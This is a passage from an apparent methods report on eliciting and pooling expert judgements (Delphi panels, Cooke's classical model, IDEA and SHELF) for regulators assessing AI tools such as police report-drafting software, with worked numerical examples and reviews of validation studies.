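How far people changed their ratings depended mostly on how far they had been from the group's median. They moved about 0.3 points towards it for each point of distance, though people with more extreme views moved by a smaller proportion. Holding a meeting increased the average change in favour of treatment by only about 0.15 points.

Profession affected people's first ratings more than age or sex did, and it also affected how they changed those ratings. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from Carpenter and colleagues' statistical models, of the gap between mental health professionals and GPs in mixed groups rating treatments for chronic fatigue. A positive number means the mental health professionals were more in favour.

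| Treatment | Gap in first round (points) | Gap in second round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Behavioural therapy | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Antidepressants | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The larger gaps shrank by a fifth to a third, while the smaller ones grew or hardly changed. Carpenter and colleagues tested many combinations of factors, so some of the finer differences may be due to chance. But the pattern fits earlier studies, most of which found that the gap between doctors who provide a treatment and other doctors stayed about the same or shrank.

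If this also holds for AI, a second round will make a dispute between police officers and defence lawyers look smaller without settling it. The mix of professions on the panel will still strongly influence the final answer, so a regulator should publish each profession's median separately for both rounds.

### Whether agreement means accuracy

Agreement can grow without making the answer more accurate. Suppose three officers estimate that 20, 30 and 40 of every 1,000 reports will contain an error that matters, while two defence lawyers estimate 80 and 100. The median is 40, but the true number is 60. If everyone moves 0.3 of the way to the median, as in the English experiment, the estimates become 26, 33, 40, 68 and 82. The range falls from 80 to 56, but the median is still 40.

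This is true for any panel. If each expert's estimate *x* moves the same fraction *k* of the way towards the median *m*, the new estimate is

*x* − *k*(*x* − *m*),

and the expert in the middle doesn't move at all. The median improves only if the people who were wrong change their minds more than the people who were right, and enough of them do so to move the middle of the group. In the example, the officers would have to learn something from the lawyers' reasons.

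Experiments suggest that this sometimes happens. In a 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of the experts' first answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, cites their work for the same conclusion but warns about the cost of several rounds and the number of people who drop out.

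In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that the people whose first forecasts were most accurate changed them least. That would explain why the median improves, since the less accurate people make most of the changes. They also found that people who saw the others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. This is a strong argument for regulators to collect and share reasons, even though it takes longer.

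The evidence has limits. Many of the early experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to police supervisors judging an AI tool. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied an earlier review by Rowe and Wright, notes that there were few validation studies and that these often omitted important details of how the panels worked. The results may also depend on the question. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes the results of earlier experiments with Delphi-like methods as mixed, and found substantial social influence even when people saw only a summary of the group's answers.

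People may also follow the majority simply because it is the majority. In a 2005 experiment, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that people in the minority moved strongly towards the majority's answer even when it was wrong. The grant reviewers described earlier also moved towards the invented scores they saw. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform and that panellists may read confidence as a sign of status. Yet Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which weighting answers by the experts' own confidence made the result less accurate.

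A larger panel doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that forecasters were more likely to change their minds with small or large groups than with medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much those changes improved the forecasts.

High agreement in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. Agreement in the first round is better evidence, because the experts had not yet seen one another's answers, though they could still share a bias or a source. A regulator should also look at why experts changed their answers. Officers who raise their estimates after a lawyer describes a kind of error they had never considered have probably learned something, while those who write only that they wanted to be closer to the group probably have not.

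### The 272-expert study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or governance, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

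Of the 272 people who started, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good for such a long survey. But of the 826 people invited through the two recruitment channels that the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed it. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend the time.

The survey covered 24 risks, such as loss of privacy, fraud and the misuse of AI in weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over five years. They did this once assuming no new precautions specific to AI, and again assuming practical, cost-effective ones. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable 14 sectors and seven groups, such as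 AI developers and users, were to each risk. They used the same scale to rate how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new precautions were taken. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. The experts thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility.

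In these estimates, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large damage to something like democracy. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad would value each death at only $100,000. An expensive wave of fraud could also qualify as a catastrophe, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. The probabilities of the 18 risks can't be added together, because one disaster could involve several of them.

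Nobody can yet check the forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

### What it found about health, education and public services

For most risks, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care received a median rating of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, for discrimination, and for overreliance and unsafe use. The paper discusses health care in its text, but education and public administration appear only in a chart of all the sectors.

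The categories are also too broad for many regulators. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists courts, police, prisons, fire services and elected offices under public administration, and law firms, accountants and marketing agencies under professional services. A regulator can therefore learn little about police reports from a single rating for public administration.

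The experts also qualified by their knowledge of a risk rather than a sector, so someone who knew about privacy rated the effect of privacy loss on hospitals, schools and farms. The rating of 4 for health care therefore reflects what privacy specialists think about hospitals, and it is no substitute for asking people who work in them.

Overreliance is probably the risk closest to an officer signing a draft without checking it. It ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose their three main concerns. The two questions were worded differently, and only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. We can't tell which difference mattered more, but a regulator that used only one of the lists could give overreliance too much or too little attention.

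For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%. If 92% of experts were within one point and 55% were on the median, the rating would count as consensus under the supplement's threshold but not under the paper's. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that Delphi results are sensitive to this kind of choice.

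When a group's median vulnerability score was 5, the highest possible, the experts reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was 3. They may really have agreed more about the extreme cases, but some of the agreement may be due to the scale. Because it ends at 5, experts who thought a group was very vulnerable and those who thought it was even more vulnerable had to give the same answer.

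### Where anchoring could have entered

The design protects the first-round ratings well against bias. Experts gave them before seeing anyone else's. The researchers also kept the description of future precautions short because a specific number, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the answers.

Later rounds were less protected because the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance to save time. An expert in a hurry could leave them unchanged, and the result would look the same as an answer the expert had reconsidered and kept. Reminding experts of their previous answers is normal in a Delphi study, but the researchers could have shown the old answer next to an empty box.

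The experts also saw charts of everyone's ratings, comments from other panellists and AI-generated summaries of those comments. One summary, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, began with "Concerned experts predict substantial to severe harm", and a later passage on practical precautions included the words "skepticism dominates". Panellists could open the full comments, but those who read only the summary relied on a language model's description of what most people thought, and a different summary might have affected them differently.

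Before the survey began, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. They did so after testing the survey on six experts, because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was sensible, but the next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion did not fit any level. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to these definitions could move some risks above or below the 10% threshold.

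None of this shows that anchoring changed the results. The paper presents the final ratings without comparing them with the first round, but the data are public, so others may be able to make that comparison. To measure the effect of the pre-filled answers, the researchers would have had to give a random half of the panel empty forms.

### Why a shared interest survives the average

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They say the experts answered anonymously and the paper reports only combined results, "limiting the potential for individual interests to influence results".

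This is right about individual interests. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's many authors work there. Even if those two wanted finance to look especially vulnerable, they could hardly move the median of such a large panel.

If most of the panel shares an interest, however, the median moves with it. The study recruited people who work on AI risk and governance, and 57% claimed expertise in governance failure. Their field gains money and influence if governments take AI risks seriously, and the panel concluded that the risks were severe and that governments had a large responsibility to act. Only nine of the 227 panellists who stated their type of employer worked at a leading AI company, so few had the opposite interest.

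The panel could still be right, since people in this field know more about the risks than most. But many of them entered it because they already thought the risks were serious. If they tend to overestimate the risks, asking 272 of them will not remove the bias, just as averaging a hundred officers' answers did not remove the officers' bias in the earlier example. Bolger and colleagues add that an apparent consensus can make people more confident in a biased answer.

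Anonymity can hide panellists' conflicts of interest. An employee of an AI company can answer more honestly if the employer never finds out, but panellists who read a comment playing down developers' responsibility can't know whether a developer wrote it. The organisers know where each panellist works, or could ask, so they can publish separate medians for industry, universities and government without naming anyone.

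Researchers get little guidance on handling conflicts of interest in Delphi studies. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Fedorowicz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 publications on how to report Delphi and similar consensus studies in medicine. Thirteen covered the definition of consensus, but only four covered conflicts of interest or funding, and only one covered ways to stop conflicts of interest from influencing the results.

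A regulator that replaced the AI specialists with doctors, lawyers, police officers or teachers would gain knowledge of the work, but the new panelists would have different shared interests, so it would need separate medians too.

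## Weighting experts by how well they answer questions with known answers

Publishing separate medians for officers and defence lawyers shows a regulator how far apart the groups are, but not whom to believe. To help decide that, the regulator can test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, began developing the best-known method of this kind, the classical model, in the late 1980s. It is a form of structured elicitation in which each expert answers alone. Scientists used it during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to study food-borne disease (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

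### Scoring an expert's probabilities

Besides the target questions, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The organisers know the true answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. For the report question, one might be: "Last spring, supervisors at one police department checked 400 AI-drafted reports. How many did they send back for correction?" General-knowledge questions would not work. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical school did significantly better than their students on technical questions, but about the same on questions outside their field.

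For every question, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calibration means how well an expert's stated probabilities match what happens, so the organisers count how many true answers fell in each interval. They then calculate

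calibration score = probability that χ² exceeds 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*),

where *I*(*s*, *p*) is the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals.

Here *N* is the number of calibration questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and *p* is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). *I* is zero if the shares match and grows as they differ more. χ² is a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large 2*N* × *I* would get by chance if the expert's probabilities were right. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

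Suppose a police sergeant, a defence lawyer and a police chief each answer ten calibration questions. For the sergeant, 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers fall in the four intervals, which gives

2 × 10 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89.

A chi-squared variable exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so the sergeant scores 0.83. That is the best possible score with ten questions, because the number of true answers in each interval must be whole. The chief's four intervals contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 true answers, which gives 21.1 and a score of about 0.0001. Seven of the ten true answers were outside the chief's 90% ranges, when only about one should have been.

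The score measures how well experts judge their own uncertainty, not how close their best guesses are. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that an expert whose middle number is exactly right nine times out of ten could still fail. An exact hit counts as falling in the second interval, so that interval would contain far too many true answers.

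### From scores to a pooled answer

Experts could do fairly well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. If the truth was always inside the range, and equally often above and below the middle number, the score would be 0.55. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question it is the sum over the four intervals of

*p* ln(*p*/*r*),

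where *r* is the interval's share of the whole range of plausible answers. That range stretches from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave, including the true answer if known, plus 10% of its width at each end. The organisers average the result over the calibration questions.

On the report question, suppose the chief's three numbers are 4, 10 and 24 errors in 1,000, the sergeant's are 20, 50 and 120, and the lawyer's are 30, 80 and 200. The plausible range then runs from 0, since a count can't be negative, to about 220. The chief puts 45% of the probability between 10 and 24, which is only 6% of that range. The formula gives the chief an information score of 2.05 on this question and the sergeant 0.55.

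An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the organisers try different values and combine the remaining experts' answers for each one. They score each set of combined answers on the calibration questions as if it came from another expert, and keep the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores. In the example, suppose the best cut-off excludes only the chief.

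| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Average information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Defence lawyer | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Police chief | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The chief would have had almost no weight even without a cut-off. Information scores differ by a factor of a few, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

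The organisers then pool the experts' probabilities, not their three numbers. They spread each expert's probability evenly within each interval. The sergeant's answers imply a 54% chance that fewer than 56 reports in 1,000 contain an error that matters, and the lawyer's imply a 28% chance. The weighted average is 0.84 × 54% + 0.16 × 28%, or about 50%, so 56 is the pooled median. The same calculation for other values gives a 5% value of 20 and a 95% value of 167. With equal weights for all three experts, the three numbers would be 5, 42 and 181. The median would be lower because of the chief's confident low answer.

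Averaging the experts' numbers directly can produce nonsense. If one expert is 90% sure that the answer is between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11, the average range is 5 to 6, where both think the answer is unlikely to be. Cooke and colleagues give an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the experts' middle estimates averaged 533. Combining their probability distributions instead gave a median close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

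### How much better than equal weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies commissioned since 2006 by public bodies and others. It scores each pooled answer by multiplying its calibration and information scores. On the questions used to set the weights (the in-sample test), performance weights did better in all but one study, and their score was typically 3.36 times that of equal weights.

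That test favours the classical model, because the same questions set the weights and judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* adds that the model is designed to maximise the same measure used to judge it. A fairer test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known in time. Colson and Cooke therefore used an out-of-sample test, setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies.

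| Test | Studies | Performance weights did better | Typical ratio of scores, performance to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Out-of-sample | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Out-of-sample | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

Performance weights would be extremely unlikely to beat equal weights in 42 of 49 comparisons if the weighting made no difference. But the gain came entirely from narrower ranges, and the average calibration score on the test questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). A study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for the test, too few to show much about whether a narrower range is too narrow. The results therefore show that performance weights make the pooled answer more precise, but they are weaker evidence that the extra precision is justified.

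Others have found smaller gains. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference in 40 studies.

Colson and Cooke reasonably reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, so the pooled chance of tails is 50%. If the organisers leave out one toss that landed tails, the first expert seems four times as good as the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%. The test then checks this forecast against the omitted toss. Such tests may therefore understate the gain from performance weights, but this doesn't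 show how large the gain is.

Weighting experts by performance seems to improve a single best estimate only slightly. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle numbers typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equal-weight pool, so errors with equal weights were only about 13% larger than with performance weights. Most of the improvement over averaging the middle numbers therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling the probabilities, which a regulator can do without calibration questions.

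Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, and tested the pooled answers on new questions. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the pooled answers ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than with equal weights, and nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. A regulator that uses performance weights should probably skip the optimised cut-off, although the size of the gain depends on the kinds of expert Calleo simulated.

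Cooke invented the classical model and co-wrote its largest validation studies, so he has a professional stake in the result. Hemming and colleagues tested the model separately on 58 people who forecast 13 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and concluded that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed in advance to do so. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) found that, for one clinical trial, the classical model and equal weights both beat the individual experts, but a facilitated group discussion did better still.

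Testing also shows that most experts judge their own uncertainty poorly. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the 49-study paper, reports that only 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05. A regulator that gives every expert equal weight cannot tell which ones are like the chief.

### What this does about interests

The weights depend on how well experts answer the questions with known answers, not on their rank, employer or reputation. The chief outranks the sergeant but gets no weight, and a vendor's engineer who answered well would get more weight than a professor who answered badly. Hemming and colleagues note that age, experience and peers' opinions rarely show in advance who will judge best.

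The scores can also reveal bias. Suppose an officer wants the tool approved and guesses too low on every calibration question about AI errors. Most of the true answers will then be above the officer's middle number. If 0, 1, 6 and 3 of them fall in the four intervals, from lowest to highest, the calibration score is about 0.01. The officer's answers get less weight whether self-interest or ignorance caused the bias, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which.

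Weighting experts this way works only if those who do well on some questions also do well on others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some people are consistently better at judging uncertainty, at least within one set of calibration questions.

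Being given zero weight can embarrass a senior official. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel in which the organisers kept individual answers and weights anonymous. A regulator could do the same, and should explain the rule before anyone answers. It should also keep a private record of who got which weight, because the result may depend on one person with a financial tie.

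### An honest record and a shaded answer

An expert can be honest on the calibration questions, where nothing is at stake, and still slant their answers to the target questions. The appendix explains that the model's scoring rule is meant to reward experts, in the long run, for stating what they believe. But it can't reward honesty on the target questions, because nobody knows the true answers.

Suppose the sergeant earns a weight of 84% and then, to help the tool get approved, answers the report question with 5, 15 and 40 instead of 20, 50 and 120. The pooled median falls from 56 to 20. With equal weights it would fall from 42 to 21. Performance weights give the sergeant more influence, so a dishonest answer distorts the pooled estimate more.

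The organisers can make shading harder by mixing unlabelled calibration questions in with the target questions. An officer who doesn't know which answers will be scored risks a lower score by shading any of them. This helps only if the two kinds of question look alike, and an officer can easily tell that a question about last spring is not a forecast. The regulator should also compare the experts' answers to the target question, and ask any heavily weighted expert whose answer is far from the others to explain why.

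Neither weighting nor averaging can correct a bias that the whole panel shares. But the regulator would still see that the whole panel had scored badly on the questions with known answers, which it could not learn by weighting every expert equally.

### Choosing calibration questions about AI

Hemming and colleagues advise that calibration questions should require the same knowledge as the target questions and have the same format. They shouldn't be easy to guess, or so hard that an expert couldn't form a judgement. At least two people who know the field should review them. Questions about future events are better than questions about the past.

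Few AI trials meet these conditions for the question about police reports, because most measured time, not errors. The blind review of police reports from Manchester comes closest, since experts could estimate what share of the reports supervisors approved. But supervisors can reject a report for reasons other than a significant error. The best source would be a sample of reports, perhaps from a single department, that someone has compared with body-camera footage.

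| Possible calibration question | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 200 AI-drafted reports from one department contained an error when checked against the footage? | Very close to the target question | Someone has to pay for the check |
| What share of the Manchester reports did supervisors approve in the blind review? | The answer exists already | Published, and tests an old version of the tool |
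| How many minutes a week did teachers save with an AI lesson planner? | A randomised trial measured it | Relevant to a panel of teachers, but not to police errors |
| How many of 1,000 reports written without AI did prosecutors send back last year? | Ages slowly | Does not involve AI |
| What will a trial that is now under way find? | Nobody can know the answer yet | The weights have to wait for the result |

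Hicks, Colson and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling*, say that it can be hard to find questions whose answers the experts don't already know. This is especially hard with AI trials, because a well-informed panel will have read about them, and anyone answering from home can look up published results. An expert who has seen the answer will score highly by remembering it, and may then be given most of the weight on a question that can't be answered from memory.

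A regulator has several ways round this. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for unpublished measurements, and police departments, hospitals and schools have plenty in their own records. Researchers could also give a regulator their results a few weeks before publication. If the organisers have to use a published trial, they can ask about a detail instead of the main result. Many people know that the Manchester trial found no time saving, but few will remember how long the average report took without the tool.

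The organisers should also supervise the session and ask the experts at the end whether they recognised any of the questions. If anyone did, the organisers should drop that question for everyone. A vendor's employee may also have seen unpublished results, so the organisers need to ask about those separately.

Questions about AI also go out of date quickly. The developers in METR's study were slower with the AI tools of early 2025, but METR's later data point to a speed-up. An expert who has kept up with newer tools might therefore do worse on a question about the old ones than a colleague who hasn't. Organisers should prefer results from the last year or so. Questions about work done without AI are a useful addition, such as how often the reports that police officers write themselves contain errors. But an expert could answer these perfectly and still know little about the AI's errors.

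Ten questions can distinguish the sergeant from the chief, but not reliably from the lawyer. The lawyer's results differ from the sergeant's by one true answer, which fell in the first interval instead of the third, yet the lawyer's calibration score is less than half as high. Williams and colleagues cite Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. A regulator should therefore use the scores to identify very poor judges, and not treat a weight of 84% as a precise measure of merit.

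Questions whose answers share a cause provide less information about an expert than the same number of independent questions. If all ten came from the Manchester trial and that department was unusual, many of the true answers would fall in the same intervals for the same reason, making a good expert look bad. Calleo estimates that in three studies with 18 to 21 related questions, the questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. That estimate depends on assumptions about how the questions are related, but it supports drawing questions from several departments, tools and kinds of measurement.

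Future results make the best calibration questions because experts can't look up the answers, so a regulator could start collecting forecasts before it needs them. Whenever a police force, hospital or school system begins a trial of an AI tool, the regulator could ask the people it may later consult to give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the results, and store their answers until the results arrive. After a few years it would know which of them to trust on questions about AI.

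## Structured discussion between estimates

A regulator that has to decide this year cannot wait for several years of forecasts, but it can still let the experts question one another. In the classical model they never talk, and in an ordinary Delphi survey they only read each other's comments, so an expert who has misunderstood the question may never find out. In IDEA and SHELF, two forms of structured elicitation, experts first answer alone and then discuss their answers before the organisers produce a result.

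### Four questions and a second private answer

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity, and its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. A typical group has 6 to 12 people, according to Hicks and colleagues, because one odd answer can distort a smaller group. The organisers look for a varied group and do not ask people in the field whom they rate most highly, since the best-regarded experts seldom do as well as people expect.

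Each expert privately answers four questions. For the report-drafting tool, they would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of reports in 1,000 with an error that matters?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number is between your lowest and highest?

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain this design in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless ranges such as 0 to 1,000. Starting with the extremes makes experts think about evidence on both sides. Experts choose their own confidence level because many find it hard to name a 5% or 95% value. A confidence level below 50% would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside their range than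 inside it, which people rarely believe.

They also advise organisers to limit anchoring by holding back background data until everyone has given a first estimate. Hicks and colleagues describe a version in which the experts get the data at the start, which is riskier if it includes the vendor's figures.

The organisers then show each expert how their answers compare with the group's, and a facilitator leads a discussion online or in person. As in the RAND/UCLA method, the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement. The experts also test one another's evidence. Afterwards, each expert answers the four questions again in private, and the organisers combine the second set of answers, for example by averaging them.

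Suppose four experts answer the report question with ranges at different confidence levels. To combine the ranges, the organisers can multiply the length of each side by 80% divided by the expert's stated confidence. This gives a rough 80% range for each expert.

| Expert | First best guess | Second lowest, best and highest | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police sergeant | 25 | 15, 35, 90 | 80% | 15 to 90 |
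| Prosecutor | 50 | 20, 50, 100 | 80% | 20 to 100 |
| Defence lawyer | 200 | 48, 90, 180 | 60% | 34 to 210 |
| Academic | 45 | 18, 45, 135 | 90% | 21 to 125 |
| Average | 80 | best guess 55 | | 23 to 131 |

The average best guess fell from 80 to 55, mainly because the lawyer had been counting all errors in the AI's drafts, including those officers later corrected. The sergeant's estimate rose after the lawyer described reports that left out an injury nobody had mentioned aloud. Both changes improve the answers, but only the sergeant's came from learning something about the tool.

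As described earlier, averaging the ends of the ranges can give a result where no expert thinks the truth is. The organisers could instead turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and pool the distributions. Hemming and colleagues caution that nobody has developed a standard way to do this with IDEA answers, which leave it unclear whether "best guess" means the most likely value or the median.

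### One distribution for an impartial observer

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group ends by agreeing on one probability distribution. According to Hicks and colleagues, the experts usually meet in person and start by practising on questions outside their field, such as how many medals different countries will win. Each expert then privately gives a lowest and highest feasible value, two quartiles and a median. The expert thinks there is a 25% chance that the truth is below the lower quartile and the same chance that it is above the upper one.

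The facilitator asks the experts to explain why their estimates differ. The group then considers what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The sergeant can therefore still think 35 is the best guess while accepting that the observer would give some weight to the lawyer's cases.

Suppose the four experts agree that the observer's lower quartile would be 32, the median 50 and the upper quartile 78. The facilitator's assistant uses software to fit a curve to these numbers. A log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values, fits them well. It gives an 80% range of about 21 to 117, and a 15% chance that more than 100 reports in 1,000 contain an error that matters. A regulator that had decided to refuse the tool if the rate exceeded 100 in 1,000 could use the 15% figure directly.

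The weak point is that the experts have to imagine the observer themselves. If six of the eight experts are police officers, the observer they imagine may think like a police officer. The facilitator also has a lot of influence, because the same person may choose the experts, supply the background material and steer the discussion.

IDEA is probably the better choice when the experts' interests conflict, because each expert's final answer stays separate and the regulator can publish a median for each profession. With SHELF, the regulator should at least publish the private estimates from before the discussion, which the organisers record anyway.

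### Whether the second estimate is better

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on questions about natural resources. The pooled answers almost always beat those of individual experts. The second round removed ambiguity in the questions and improved the judgements further. The practical guide also cites evidence that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process makes the answers more accurate.

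This is encouraging, but IDEA's developers did much of this research and have a professional stake in the result. Comparing an expert's first and second answers also can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of having more time to think. For SHELF, the clinical-trial comparison mentioned earlier, in which group discussion beat the classical model, is a good sign but covers only one trial.

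Even when a regulator can't check the answers, it can learn from the second round whether its question was clear. If most of the changes come from experts who had misread the question, the wording was poor, and the regulator should fix it before asking anyone else.

### Fifty estimates each on ransomware

Researchers have already used IDEA to estimate risks from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The researchers wanted to know how much AI would raise each of these numbers.

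The researchers asked human experts about only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors in the model of the attack at five levels of AI ability, with each level defined by the hardest task the AI could solve in a standard set of hacking tests. For each of these 50 estimates, they had to give a range, a confidence level and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers online, led by people with a record of accurate forecasting, and went through the estimates again.

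This process is a lot of work for a busy professional. Hemming and colleagues' timetable of two to six weeks assumes no more than 20 to 30 questions. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), puts the work at up to a month part-time per expert for one model. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later analysed the experts' written reasons and found that 13% of the boxes for them were blank.

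Two experts also gave questionable estimates. One gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. The other gave a figure three times lower than the researchers' estimate for attacks without AI, and seems to have overlooked that estimate. The experts needed it because they had to say how much AI would change it, but it could also have anchored their answers.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The spread of their answers fell by about a quarter after the discussion, on Lorenz and Fritz's measure. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell whether the experts moved closer to the truth or only to one another. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

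They also tried a check that a regulator could copy with little effort. Before sending 12 probabilities to an expert reviewer, they falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. He was only one person, but this suggests that he was not simply accepting the numbers. A regulator that plants errors should tell the reviewer afterwards and remove them all from the assessment.

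### When nobody knows both the work and the AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Participants said that meaningful estimates need both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI, and that people with both are very rare. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, some of whom also developed the cyber models and so have met this problem themselves, expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common.

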